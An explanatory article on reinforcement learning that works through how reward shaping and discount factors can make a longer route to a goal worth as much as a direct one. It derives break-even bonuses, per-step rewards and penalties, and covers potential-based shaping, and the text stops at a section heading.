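# How reward shaping can make indirect and direct strategies equally valued under discounted return

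## Rewards, discounting and what it means for two strategies to tie

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever collects more reward over a whole run. Designers commonly add extra rewards along the way (reward shaping) to guide the agent before its first success. They also commonly discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Together, shaping and discounting can make a longer route to a goal worth exactly as much as a shorter one, or more. A designer who looks only at discounted figures, or only at undiscounted totals, can miss this.

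### States, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, such as a cell of a maze, a position on a chessboard, or the joint angles of a robot arm. The agent picks an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward that depends on s, a and s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. So if the agent may collect a bonus only once, the state has to record whether it already has.

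A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action. "Strategy" is the everyday word for the same thing. An agent that follows a policy from some start until it reaches a terminal state, where the run ends, collects a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The return is their sum. The discounted return weights each reward by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

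G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A reward on step n is delayed by n − 1 steps and has weight γⁿ⁻¹, so the first reward counts in full. At γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

Either the environment or the policy may be random, so we use the expected return. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The value of an action, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted return of an agent that takes action a in s and then follows π. The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

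An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. There may be several, but they all share one value function, written V* for states and Q* for actions (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). In a finite process with γ below 1, the optimal deterministic policies are exactly those that choose an action with the highest Q* in every state (Lee, 2026, *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*). If ten states have two best actions each and every other state has one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal deterministic policies. Any random mixture of the best actions is also optimal.

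### Two routes to one goal

Suppose an agent can reach a goal from the same starting point by a direct route, arriving on step 4, or an indirect route, arriving on step 8. Reaching the goal gives a reward of R = 1 and ends the run. All other steps give no reward, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

The direct route is then worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the roundabout one 0.9⁷ = 0.478. The value gap, the return of the direct strategy minus that of the roundabout one, is 0.251. Applying the recursion backwards from the goal also gives 0.729 for the direct route. The last state before the goal has value 1, the one before that 0.9, the next 0.81, and the start 0.729.

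Sources differ by one step in the exponent they use for discounting. In an example with γ = 0.99, Murphy values a terminal reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach at 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, whereas the formula above would use an exponent of 14. Under Murphy's convention, the two routes are worth 0.656 and 0.430. Every value is multiplied by an extra factor of 0.9, so the ranking and any ties stay the same, but the gap between the routes shrinks to 0.226.

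The gap depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Direct route | Roundabout route | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.117 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.478 | 0.251 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.038 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is γ³(1 − γ⁴), which peaks at about 0.303 when γ is near 0.81. It is zero at γ = 1, where delay doesn't reduce the value of a reward, and at γ = 0, where only the very next reward counts and neither route gives one on its first step. Murphy shows the same pattern in a row of five cells with a reward of 1 for entering the cell at one end. In the middle cell, moving towards the goal and moving away from it have the same value when γ = 1, because the agent can still turn round and arrive later. When γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value.

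### Why designers discount

One reason to discount, already visible in the table, is that it favors the faster route. The doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a navigation task that gives a reward of +1 on success. Without discounting, the agent has no incentive to arrive quickly, while with discounting, every wasted step lowers its return. A reward of −1 on every step until the goal also favors the faster route, even with γ = 1, because the direct route then returns −4 and the roundabout route −8. W. Bradley Knox, a researcher on reward design, prefers this approach for tasks that end. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises leaving all such tasks undiscounted, arguing that people do not judge outcomes by exponential discounting and that it makes returns harder to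 read.

Discounting keeps returns finite in tasks that never end. Without it, an agent that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have infinite returns, so the totals can't be used to compare them. At γ = 0.9, their returns are 10 and 20. Some tasks also have a natural value for γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives two interpretations of γ. It can express how much less a later reward is worth, as in economics, or it can mean that the run has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after any given step. Under the second interpretation, 0.729 is the probability that the run lasts long enough for the direct route to reach the goal.

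The remaining reason concerns learning, and in practice it may determine the choice of γ. Value iteration, a basic method for computing Q*, applies the recursion repeatedly. Lee restates the classical guarantee that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Guaranteeing that the error falls to a tenth takes 22 passes at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99. A lower γ can also help when agents learn from samples. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, a penalty that restrains overfitting when data are scarce. In the experiments reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), larger discount factors eased long-horizon planning but made learning less stable.

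There are often two discount factors, and Knox keeps them separate. One is part of the problem and defines the return by which the designer ranks policies. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm, usually 0.99 or less in the deep-learning papers Knox has seen. A designer may judge runs by their undiscounted totals while the algorithm trains on discounted return, so two strategies can tie under one measure but not the other.

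### Why designers add rewards

The two-route task gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal. Suppose the agent has four possible moves at each step and only one of them continues the direct route. An agent moving at random then completes the four-step route once in 256 attempts on average. If the route had 20 steps, the chance would be about one in a trillion. Practitioners call this kind of reward sparse, and the usual remedy is to add a shaping reward F, so that the agent trains on r + F instead of r. F might reward the agent for getting closer to the goal or passing a checkpoint.

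Murphy warns that such additions can change which policy is optimal. One form, potential-based shaping, provably preserves the optimal policies under certain conditions. Shaping is common despite this risk. Of the 19 papers on autonomous driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used it.

### What counts as a tie

Two strategies tie when they have equal expected return from the same start, that is, when the value gap is zero. Several quite different situations can meet this definition.

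Whether two strategies tie depends on γ, so a statement that they tie is incomplete without it. The two routes tie in undiscounted total (1 against 1) but not in discounted return at γ = 0.9. Strategies can also tie in discounted return but differ in undiscounted total. Knox gives the example of an agent at a junction of two loops, either of which it can repeat forever. A lap of the left loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, while a lap of the right loop gives 0 and then 2. Valued from the junction, a left lap is worth 1 and a right lap 2γ. The left loop is therefore better when γ is below 0.5 and the right loop when it is above. At exactly 0.5 they tie, although the right loop gives twice as much total reward over any number of completed laps.

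Because the definition uses expected return, two strategies can tie without ever producing the same result in a single run. Suppose a risky shortcut reaches the goal on step 4 with probability 0.656 and otherwise fails for good. At γ = 0.9 its expected return is 0.656 × 0.729 = 0.478, the same as for the safe eight-step route. A designer may care strongly about the difference between a slow success and an about one-in-three chance of failure, but expected return does not reflect that difference.

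Two policies trivially have the same return if they differ only in states the agent never visits. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertain dynamics, makes the related point that a policy can be optimal for a given start and still choose badly in states it never reaches from there. The ties that matter to a designer are between strategies that behave differently on the way to the goal.

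### Gaps too small to matter

An exact tie requires exact numbers, so most designers will more often meet a small gap between two strategies. The usual formal way to handle such a gap is to set a tolerance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* defines a policy as ε-optimal if its return is at most ε below the best achievable. With ε = 0.05, the roundabout route is ε-optimal at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9.

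Whether 0.05 is small depends on the scale of the rewards. If the reward for reaching the goal were 100 instead of 1, every gap in the table would be a hundred times larger, but the optimal policies would be the same. One sensible comparison is with the error in the agent's own value estimates. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can choose a suboptimal action only where the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, is at most twice the estimation error. *A Convergence Framework for Deep $V$-Learning* (2026) uses a bound of this kind. If the first step commits the agent to one route, errors below 0.125 cannot reverse the choice at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 0.99 the limit is 0.019.

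The action gap can understate how far apart two strategies are, though. Suppose the agent can turn back after one step of the detour. It would then reach the goal on step 6, for a return of 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so the action gap at the start is only 0.139. But a fixed policy that takes the detour's first step and then turns back would repeat those two moves forever and never reach the goal. The best fixed policy that differs at the start follows the whole detour, and its return is 0.251 below the direct route's. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) introduced the policy gap to measure this. It is the smallest difference in value, at a given state, between a policy and any other that acts differently there. As the policy gap nears zero, it should become harder for a learning algorithm to identify the optimal policy.

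*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that when the action gap is small, the agent is more likely to confuse the two actions, but the loss from confusing them is also small. That loss is measured in return. At γ = 0.999, the roundabout route gives up 0.004 of return and takes twice as many steps. If those steps burn fuel or keep a customer waiting, the mistake matters despite the small gap, because the reward function barely penalizes something the designer cares about.

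### Why a designer should care

A reward function and a discount factor together rank policies by expected return, and the training objective contains no other guidance. When two strategies tie, meaning they have the same expected return, the objective gives no reason to learn one rather than the other. Sometimes a tie is correct, as when two equally short paths lead around a pillar and the designer probably has no preference between them.

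A tie becomes a problem when the designer prefers one of the tied strategies, because something other than reward must then decide between them. Theoretical papers also need a tie-breaking rule whenever they require a single answer. Lee assumes a fixed rule wherever several actions have the highest value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) numbers all possible distributions of outcomes in a fixed order and, among those that maximise reward, takes the one with the lowest number. This rule is adequate for a proof, but it does not take into account which outcome anyone wanted.

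In the two-route example without shaping, discounting makes the direct strategy's return 0.251 higher than the indirect strategy's. A shaping reward that the agent can collect only on the roundabout route reduces this difference by the reward's discounted value.

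## How large a bonus makes the longer route worth as much

In the two-route example, the direct strategy's discounted return is 0.251 higher, so a bonus on the roundabout route produces a tie when the bonus has a discounted value of 0.251. To find the size of the bonus, we list each route's rewards step by step, using a letter for the unknown bonus. We then calculate the discounted return of each route, set the two equal and solve for the letter.

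If the roundabout route gives a bonus B on step 4, its rewards are 0, 0, 0, B, 0, 0, 0, 1, while the direct route's are 0, 0, 0, 1. The discounted sum is 0.729B + 0.478 for the roundabout route and 0.729 for the direct route, so the two are equal when B = 0.344.

The equation is easy to solve because B enters it linearly. *Exercise 17.7*, a textbook problem on how the best policy changes with the reward per step, gives the hint that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with that reward. The same is true of any single added reward. Plotted against the size of the reward, each strategy's value is a straight line, and the slope is the discounted number of times the strategy collects it. This gives a shortcut:

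break-even size = (value gap without the added reward) ÷ (discounted count on the roundabout route − discounted count on the direct route)

Each strategy's discounted return is a linear function of the added reward, with a slope equal to the discounted number of times the strategy collects it. If the slopes differ, the two returns are equal at exactly one value of the reward, and the gap between them grows in proportion to the distance from that value. If the slopes are the same, changing the reward doesn't change the gap.

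### A one-off bonus at a waypoint

Let the direct route take n steps and the roundabout route m steps, and let the bonus fall on step k of the roundabout route. Then the break-even bonus is

B = R(γⁿ⁻¹ − γᵐ⁻¹)/γᵏ⁻¹

In the example, the required bonus is 0.344 on step 4 but only 0.279 on step 2, because discounting reduces an earlier bonus less. Measured from the start, a bonus on step 2 keeps 90% of its value and one on step 4 keeps 73%, and either must contribute 0.251 to the discounted return. On step 7, just before the goal, the bonus would have to be 0.472.

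Designers use bonuses of roughly this size. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite a +0.2 bonus for picking up a key as an example of common practice. They point out that rewarding a milestone only once stops the reward from piling up but can still change which run is preferable. The method in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) rewards language-model agents for completing milestones and credits the actions leading up to each one, with less credit for earlier actions.

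A bonus of 0.2 on step 4 of the roundabout route is worth 0.146 at the start, so the direct route stays ahead by 0.105. Adding another 0.2 on step 2 puts the roundabout route ahead by 0.075. Neither bonus reaches its own break-even size, so the designer would miss the reversal by checking them one at a time instead of summing the discounted values of all the bonuses on the route.

A longer detour needs a larger bonus, but only up to a limit. As m grows, the goal at the end of the detour contributes less to the return, and the break-even bonus approaches Rγⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is 1 for a bonus on step 4 and 0.81 for one on step 2. A bonus above this limit makes the detour worth more than the direct route even if the agent never reaches the goal.

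Large bonuses are less of a problem when every route includes them. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) studied bonuses of equal size that the agent can collect once each, in environments without randomness. They proved that if every route to the goal passes the same waypoints in the same order, the optimal policy still takes the shortest path. The agent then collects the same bonuses on any route, and collects them soonest on the shortest one. They give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door before it can move on.

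When routes pass different waypoints, a designer may not know every detour in advance. Zhai and colleagues give a condition that needs only a few distances. Suppose the goal is n steps away, the nearest waypoint is k steps away, and each waypoint is at least h steps from the next and from the goal. If R is at least B/(1 − γʰ), the most tempting alternative to the direct route is to collect one bonus and reach the goal h steps later. The shortest path is then sure to win if

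γⁿ⁻¹R > γᵏ⁻¹(B + γʰR)

If R is smaller than B/(1 − γʰ), the comparison is with an endless string of bonuses h steps apart. In both cases the theorem also requires n to be less than k + h − 1. With n, k and h all equal to 4, as in the two-route example, the condition holds for any B below 0.344, which is the break-even bonus. If waypoints could be as close as two steps apart, it would hold only for B below 0.19.

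They also tested trained agents in a grid maze where locked doors block three routes to the goal. Agents received a bonus of 2 for each key they picked up and each door they opened, with γ = 0.9. The shortest route took 12 steps. With a goal reward of 10, all 100 agents took 24 steps and collected 12 in bonuses after 3,150 training episodes. With a goal reward of 1,000, the agents averaged 12.2 steps and 4.5 in bonuses.

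The longer route breaks even when its extra bonuses make up for reaching the goal on step 24 instead of step 12. That delay reduces the return by R(0.9¹¹ − 0.9²³), or about 0.225R, where R is the goal reward. If R is 10, the reduction is 2.25, which the extra bonuses can outweigh, but if R is 1,000, it is 225, far more than all the bonuses together.

A designer can also keep the bonus fixed and solve for the goal reward. With a bonus of 0.5 on step 4, the two routes in the running example tie at R = 1.454, and any larger goal reward makes the direct route better. More generally, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) state in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* that for any two routes of different finite length, some value of the terminal state puts their discounted returns in the desired order.

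Small changes break the tie at B = 0.344. Each row of the table changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. A positive gap means the direct route is better.

| Change | New value gap |
|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.33 | +0.010 |
| Bonus of 0.36 | −0.012 |
| Bonus on step 3 | −0.028 |
| Bonus on step 5 | +0.025 |
| Roundabout route takes 7 steps | −0.053 |
| Roundabout route takes 9 steps | +0.048 |
| Direct route takes 5 steps | −0.073 |

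Changing a route's length by a single step affects the comparison between routes more than changing the bonus by 4 or 5%. A designer who tunes a bonus on one map therefore can't assume that the ranking will hold on a slightly different one. This analysis assumes that the agent can collect each bonus only once. If it can collect a bonus repeatedly by going in circles, the discounted number of collections isn't fixed. The section on detours and loops covers that case.

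### A reward on every step

Some shaping rewards come on every step, such as a reward for staying upright or for not crashing. Suppose the agent receives c on every step before arrival and R on arrival. A route of n steps then pays c on n − 1 steps, and its value is

c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻²) + γⁿ⁻¹R

The sum in brackets equals (1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ). Substituting it and collecting the terms in γⁿ⁻¹ gives

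c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ⁻¹(R − c/(1 − γ))

The length of the route appears only in the factor γⁿ⁻¹. If the bracket after it is zero, length has no effect on value at all. That happens at

c = (1 − γ)R

which is 0.1 in the example. The quantity c/(1 − γ) is what an agent would collect by walking around forever, so at this point it also makes no difference whether the agent ever arrives.

| c | Direct route | Roundabout route | Never arriving |
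|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.478 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.865 | 0.739 | 0.5 |
| 0.09 | 0.973 | 0.948 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.027 | 1.052 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.271 | 1.522 | 2 |

The threshold is the value of c at which delaying arrival by one step leaves the return unchanged. The extra step earns the agent c, but the delay reduces the value of the goal reward by a fraction 1 − γ. Shorter routes are better when c is below 0.1, because the loss is larger than the gain. Above 0.1, the gain is larger at every step, so the agent does best by never arriving. At c = 0.11, the roundabout route therefore beats the direct one, but neither is optimal.

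Unlike the tie from a one-off bonus, this tie holds for any route lengths, but it depends on c and R. The value gap between the two routes is (γⁿ⁻¹ − γᵐ⁻¹)(R − c/(1 − γ)), so lowering c from 0.1 to 0.09 or raising R from 1 to 1.1 puts the direct route ahead by 0.025. Raising c to 0.11 puts the longer route ahead by the same amount.

An implementation detail can move the threshold. If the code pays c on the arrival step as well, the agent receives R + c on arrival. Replacing R by R + c in the tie condition gives c = (1 − γ)(R + c), and solving for c gives

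c = (1 − γ)R/γ

or 0.111 in the example. Yin and colleagues prove a result of this form for environments without randomness. They pay the same reward on every step and treat the end of the run as a state with a value of its own, which corresponds to R/γ here. The preferred run length flips where that value equals c/(1 − γ), and their proof covers runs that never end.

At the break-even c, a time limit makes never arriving worth less than arriving in time. If training ends each run after T steps and counts no later reward, an agent that has not arrived by then has collected R(1 − γᵀ), which is 0.878 for a limit of 20 steps. Every route that arrives in time is still worth 1, so those routes remain tied. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) derives the same factor for navigation agents trained with a limit of 324 steps. There, adding a constant to the shaping function changes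 the return of every run that ends in a terminal state by the same amount, and the return of a run that reaches the limit by 1 − γᵀ times that amount.

At γ = 1, the threshold (1 − γ)R is zero, so any positive reward per step makes longer runs better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a grid world where the agent receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal. Changing the −1 to +1 makes every optimal policy avoid the goal. Adding a constant to all rewards is harmless only when all runs from a given state have the same length, which is rare in tasks that end on success.

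In parts of the same paper's delivery task, the bonus exactly meets the undiscounted threshold. Each step on ordinary road gives a reward of -1, and a coin on a cell adds 1 and does not disappear. A step onto a road cell with a coin therefore gives zero reward, so any number of these steps can be added to a route without lowering its undiscounted return.

Zhai and colleagues found that a reward for survival made an agent win far less often in a small Pacman game. The agent's reward was 10 for winning, -10 for losing and 1 for each food pellet. After 2,500 training episodes, it won 98.4% of its games. When the designers added a reward of 1 for every step on which the ghost did not catch Pacman, it won 12.9%. It spent its time dodging the ghost instead of eating the food it needed to win, and the ghost eventually caught it.

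### Charges and risky shortcuts

A penalty (a negative reward) applied at every step of both routes can't make them equally valuable, because the longer route accumulates more of it. In the example, a penalty of 0.04 per step before arrival widens the gap from 0.251 to 0.351. To lower the direct route's value to that of the detour, the penalty has to reduce the direct route's return more than the detour's.

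A single charge on step j of the direct route, say for crossing a risky cell, makes the two routes equal in value when its size is R(γⁿ⁻¹ − γᵐ⁻¹)/γʲ⁻¹. This is the bonus formula with the charge's step in place of the bonus's. On step 2, the break-even charge is 0.279, and raising it to 0.3 puts the roundabout route ahead by 0.019. If all three steps before the goal are risky, the break-even charge is about 0.093 on each. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses path lengths to set a penalty so large that a longer path with a small charge on every step beats a shorter one that enters a forbidden region even once. It adds that a smaller penalty often works in practice.

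If the shortcut can fail, the tie is in expected return. Suppose the direct route succeeds with probability q, and otherwise the run ends on step n with a charge L. The strategies tie at

q = (γᵐ⁻ⁿR + L)/(R + L)

With no charge for failure this gives 0.656, the risky shortcut from the previous section. With L = 1, the direct route has to succeed 82.8% of the time to keep up with the safe one. A designer who knows q can solve for L instead:

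L = (q − γᵐ⁻ⁿ)R/(1 − q)

The break-even penalty L is 2.44 if the direct route succeeds 90% of the time (q = 0.90) and 33.4 if it succeeds 99% of the time. Near break-even, a small error in q can change which route is worth more. With L fixed at 2.44, the direct route is ahead by 0.025 at q = 0.91 and behind by the same amount at q = 0.89.

A designer cannot settle such a choice by ranking the outcomes alone. Knox and colleagues describe a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability, where losing gives −10. The two actions have the same expected reward when winning gives 10. The outcomes rank as win, safe, lose whether winning gives 9 or 11, but the safe action is optimal at 9 and the risky one at 11.

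A charge per step can also make risk more attractive. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works through a standard example in which a robot moves on a small grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.1 each. Gao varies the reward for entering any other cell and finds the following behavior:

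| Reward per step | Optimal behavior |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Head for +1 without any risk of slipping into −1, even if that means bumping into walls |
| −0.04 | Take the safer route to +1, accepting a little risk |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1, accepting the risk |
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |

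At a threshold where the optimal policy changes, the policies on either side have equal value. In the second band, lowering the reward per step from −0.022 to −0.023 is enough to make some risk worthwhile.

In the last row, the tie is between reaching the goal and giving up. Suppose that a pit next to the start of the two-route example ends the run on step 1 with a reward of −1, and that each step that reaches neither the pit nor the goal gives a reward of −p. The direct route is better than the pit as long as p is below 0.638. If only the roundabout route is open, the limit drops to 0.283.

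*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes the same problem in simulated movement tasks, where a run ends early if the body leaves a permitted region. If every step is penalized, ending the run as soon as possible can be a good strategy. Practitioners discourage this with a penalty for early termination or with an "alive bonus" on every step that does not end the run. The alive bonus is a step reward, so the upper limit on c from the previous case applies to it.

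Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, combine the two limits in one rule for tasks with goals and obstacles, both of which end the run:

obstacle reward < (reward per ordinary step)/(1 − γ) < goal reward

The middle term is the value of wandering forever. The right-hand inequality makes an early arrival better than a late one, and the left-hand inequality makes a late failure better than an early one. In stochastic environments, the rule guarantees that no other policy can reach the goal sooner, reach it more often, or avoid obstacles better than the optimal policy without doing worse in another of these respects. The rule does not determine how much risk of failure a faster arrival is worth.

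Requiring only that obstacles get the lowest reward and goals the highest is a much weaker condition. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions that satisfied only this ordering, on a version of the grid that Gao uses with γ = 0.9, and 90.5% of them led to a policy that another policy beat in this sense. One bad example gives −1 for the obstacle, −0.9 per ordinary step and 0 for the goal. Wandering forever is worth −9, so hitting the obstacle is better than wandering. Another example gives −1, −0.1 and +1, which puts the obstacle reward exactly on the boundary. Every failure is then worth −1 however long it takes, although the optimal policy on that grid still passes their test.

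A penalty also has to be larger when failure comes long after the mistake that caused it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers unsafe states that the agent can never leave and that cost C on every step. After an unsafe action, the agent enters one within H steps. In the worst case it earns the highest possible reward until then, while the safe alternative earns only the lowest possible reward forever. Setting these two values equal gives

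C = (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

and any larger C makes the safe action better. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.37 if failure follows within 3 steps and 1.87 if it can take 10. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) likewise finds a critical penalty that depends on the longest time to failure, the rewards and the discount rate. *ROSARL* (2023) bounds the penalty using the size of the environment and how much control the agent has over where it ends up.

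The main break-even conditions, with their values in the two-route example, are:

| Added term | Condition for a tie | In the example | Above that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus B on step k of the roundabout route | B = R(γⁿ⁻¹ − γᵐ⁻¹)/γᵏ⁻¹ | 0.344 on step 4, 0.279 on step 2 | Roundabout route is better |
| Reward c on every step before arrival | c = (1 − γ)R | 0.1 | Longer is better, never arriving is best |
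| Reward c on every step including arrival | c = (1 − γ)R/γ | 0.111 | Longer is better, never arriving is best |
| Charge on step j of the direct route | R(γⁿ⁻¹ − γᵐ⁻¹)/γʲ⁻¹ | 0.279 on step 2 | Roundabout route is better |
| Chance q that the direct route succeeds, with charge L for failure | q = (γᵐ⁻ⁿR + L)/(R + L) | 0.656 at L = 0, 0.828 at L = 1 | Direct route is better |

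## Why potential-based shaping leaves gaps and ties unchanged

The added rewards in the previous section shift the value gap because, after discounting, one route collects more of them than the other. A shaping reward that gave every route from the same start the same discounted amount would leave the gap alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a whole family of such rewards. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives, on top of the task's own reward,

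F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this reward added exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds for any Φ, even a badly chosen one, that meets certain conditions in endless runs and at terminal states.

### The potentials cancel along the way

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

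[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears as +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket and as −γΦ(s₁) in the second, so it cancels. The same happens to every state between the first and the last. After N steps,

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

A sum that collapses like this is called telescoping. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every strategy because they all start at s₀, so only γᴺΦ(s_N) can differ between strategies. If runs never end, this term shrinks to zero as N grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If runs do end, the term is zero when the designer sets Φ to zero at every terminal state.

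Every strategy's return from s₀ then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the value gap in the two-route example stays at 0.251. Strategies that tied before still tie, and no new ties appear. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ordering of policies, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, and not just the optimal ones. A policy within 0.05 of the best also remains within 0.05.

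The shaping terms cancel within each run, so the result also holds when outcomes are random. The risky shortcut that succeeds 65.6% of the time still ties with the safe eight-step route. The original theorem covers policies that act on the full state, and *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* uses the same cancellation to extend the guarantee to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

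In the previous section, a bonus of 0.344 for reaching the waypoint on step 4 of the roundabout route made the two routes tie. To give that bonus through a potential, the designer can set Φ to 0.382 at the waypoint and to zero everywhere else. The agent then receives 0.9 × 0.382 = 0.344 on arriving at the waypoint and loses 0.382 on leaving it. Because the loss comes one step later, it cancels the bonus after discounting, and the roundabout route is worth 0.478 again.

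The loss that offsets the bonus can also come later. If the potential rises by a factor of 1/γ on each further step of the detour, shaping adds nothing to the agent's reward until it reaches the goal, where it loses 0.524. A bonus given through a potential is therefore always offset by a later loss, which grows by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay.

### Moving the loss to the moment of the mistake

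The same result holds for action values. The lecture slides by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the proof. The best value of an action satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

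This is the recursion for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal action values in the shaped task are therefore the original ones minus Φ(s). The same shift applies to the values of any fixed policy. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their ranking and the differences between them stay the same. Shaping therefore doesn't change the action gap at the start of the two routes or the estimation error an agent can tolerate there.

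If Φ equals V*, the best achievable value of each state, the shaped task has an optimal value of zero everywhere. Suppose the first step commits the agent to one of the two routes. The potentials and the total rewards (task plus shaping) are then:

| Step | Direct: Φ after step | Direct: total reward | Roundabout: Φ after step | Roundabout: total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.531 | −0.251 |
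| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.656 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 (goal) | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | 0.81 | 0 |
| 6 | – | – | 0.9 | 0 |
| 7 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | – | – | 0 (goal) | 0 |

The start has a potential of 0.729. Entering the roundabout route gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.531 − 0.729 = −0.251. Without shaping, the agent would lose the same amount only through arriving later, and it would have to finish both routes to discover the difference. On the last step, the agent gives up a potential of 1, which cancels the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

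If the agent can turn back, the loss is spread over two steps. Entering the detour loses only the action gap of 0.139. Going one step further loses another 0.125, which is 0.112 when discounted to the start, so the total is again 0.251. Turning back and carrying on then both take six more steps, so they tie, and shaping doesn't change this tie either.

A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate. Klassen describes two of the estimates that Ng and colleagues tested. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. The second potential rewards milestones, as designers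 usually want, without the risk that the bonus will make a detour worthwhile.

### The discount factor has to match

The cancellation works only if the shaping formula uses the same γ as the return. With Φ = V* and γ = 0.9, the undiscounted shaped totals are 0 for the direct route and −0.251 for the roundabout one, although both routes total 1 without shaping or discounting. A designer who plots undiscounted shaped totals would therefore see a gap that is absent from the task's own undiscounted totals.

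The opposite can also happen, and bad behavior can look good. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits the shaping reward into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. The second is added at every step, even if the agent stands still, and is positive wherever the potential is negative. In the paper's navigation tasks, γ is 0.99 and the potential is minus the remaining distance as a fraction of the starting distance. An agent that stays at the start receives 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over the 324-step limit. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps receives only about 2 in total, with about 1.1 from shaping and 0.94 from the task. With discounting at 0.99, success has the higher return, at about 1.78 compared with 0.96 for standing still.

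Potentials can change during training, for instance when the agent learns them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the condition under which the sum still telescopes: each step has to use the potential of s at the time the agent leaves s and the potential of s′ at the time it arrives in s′. Many algorithms store old steps and train on them again. If such an algorithm updates the potential of s′ but keeps the old value for s, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the potential-based form, although the learner then faces a slightly different shaped task after each update.

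### Why no other form is always safe

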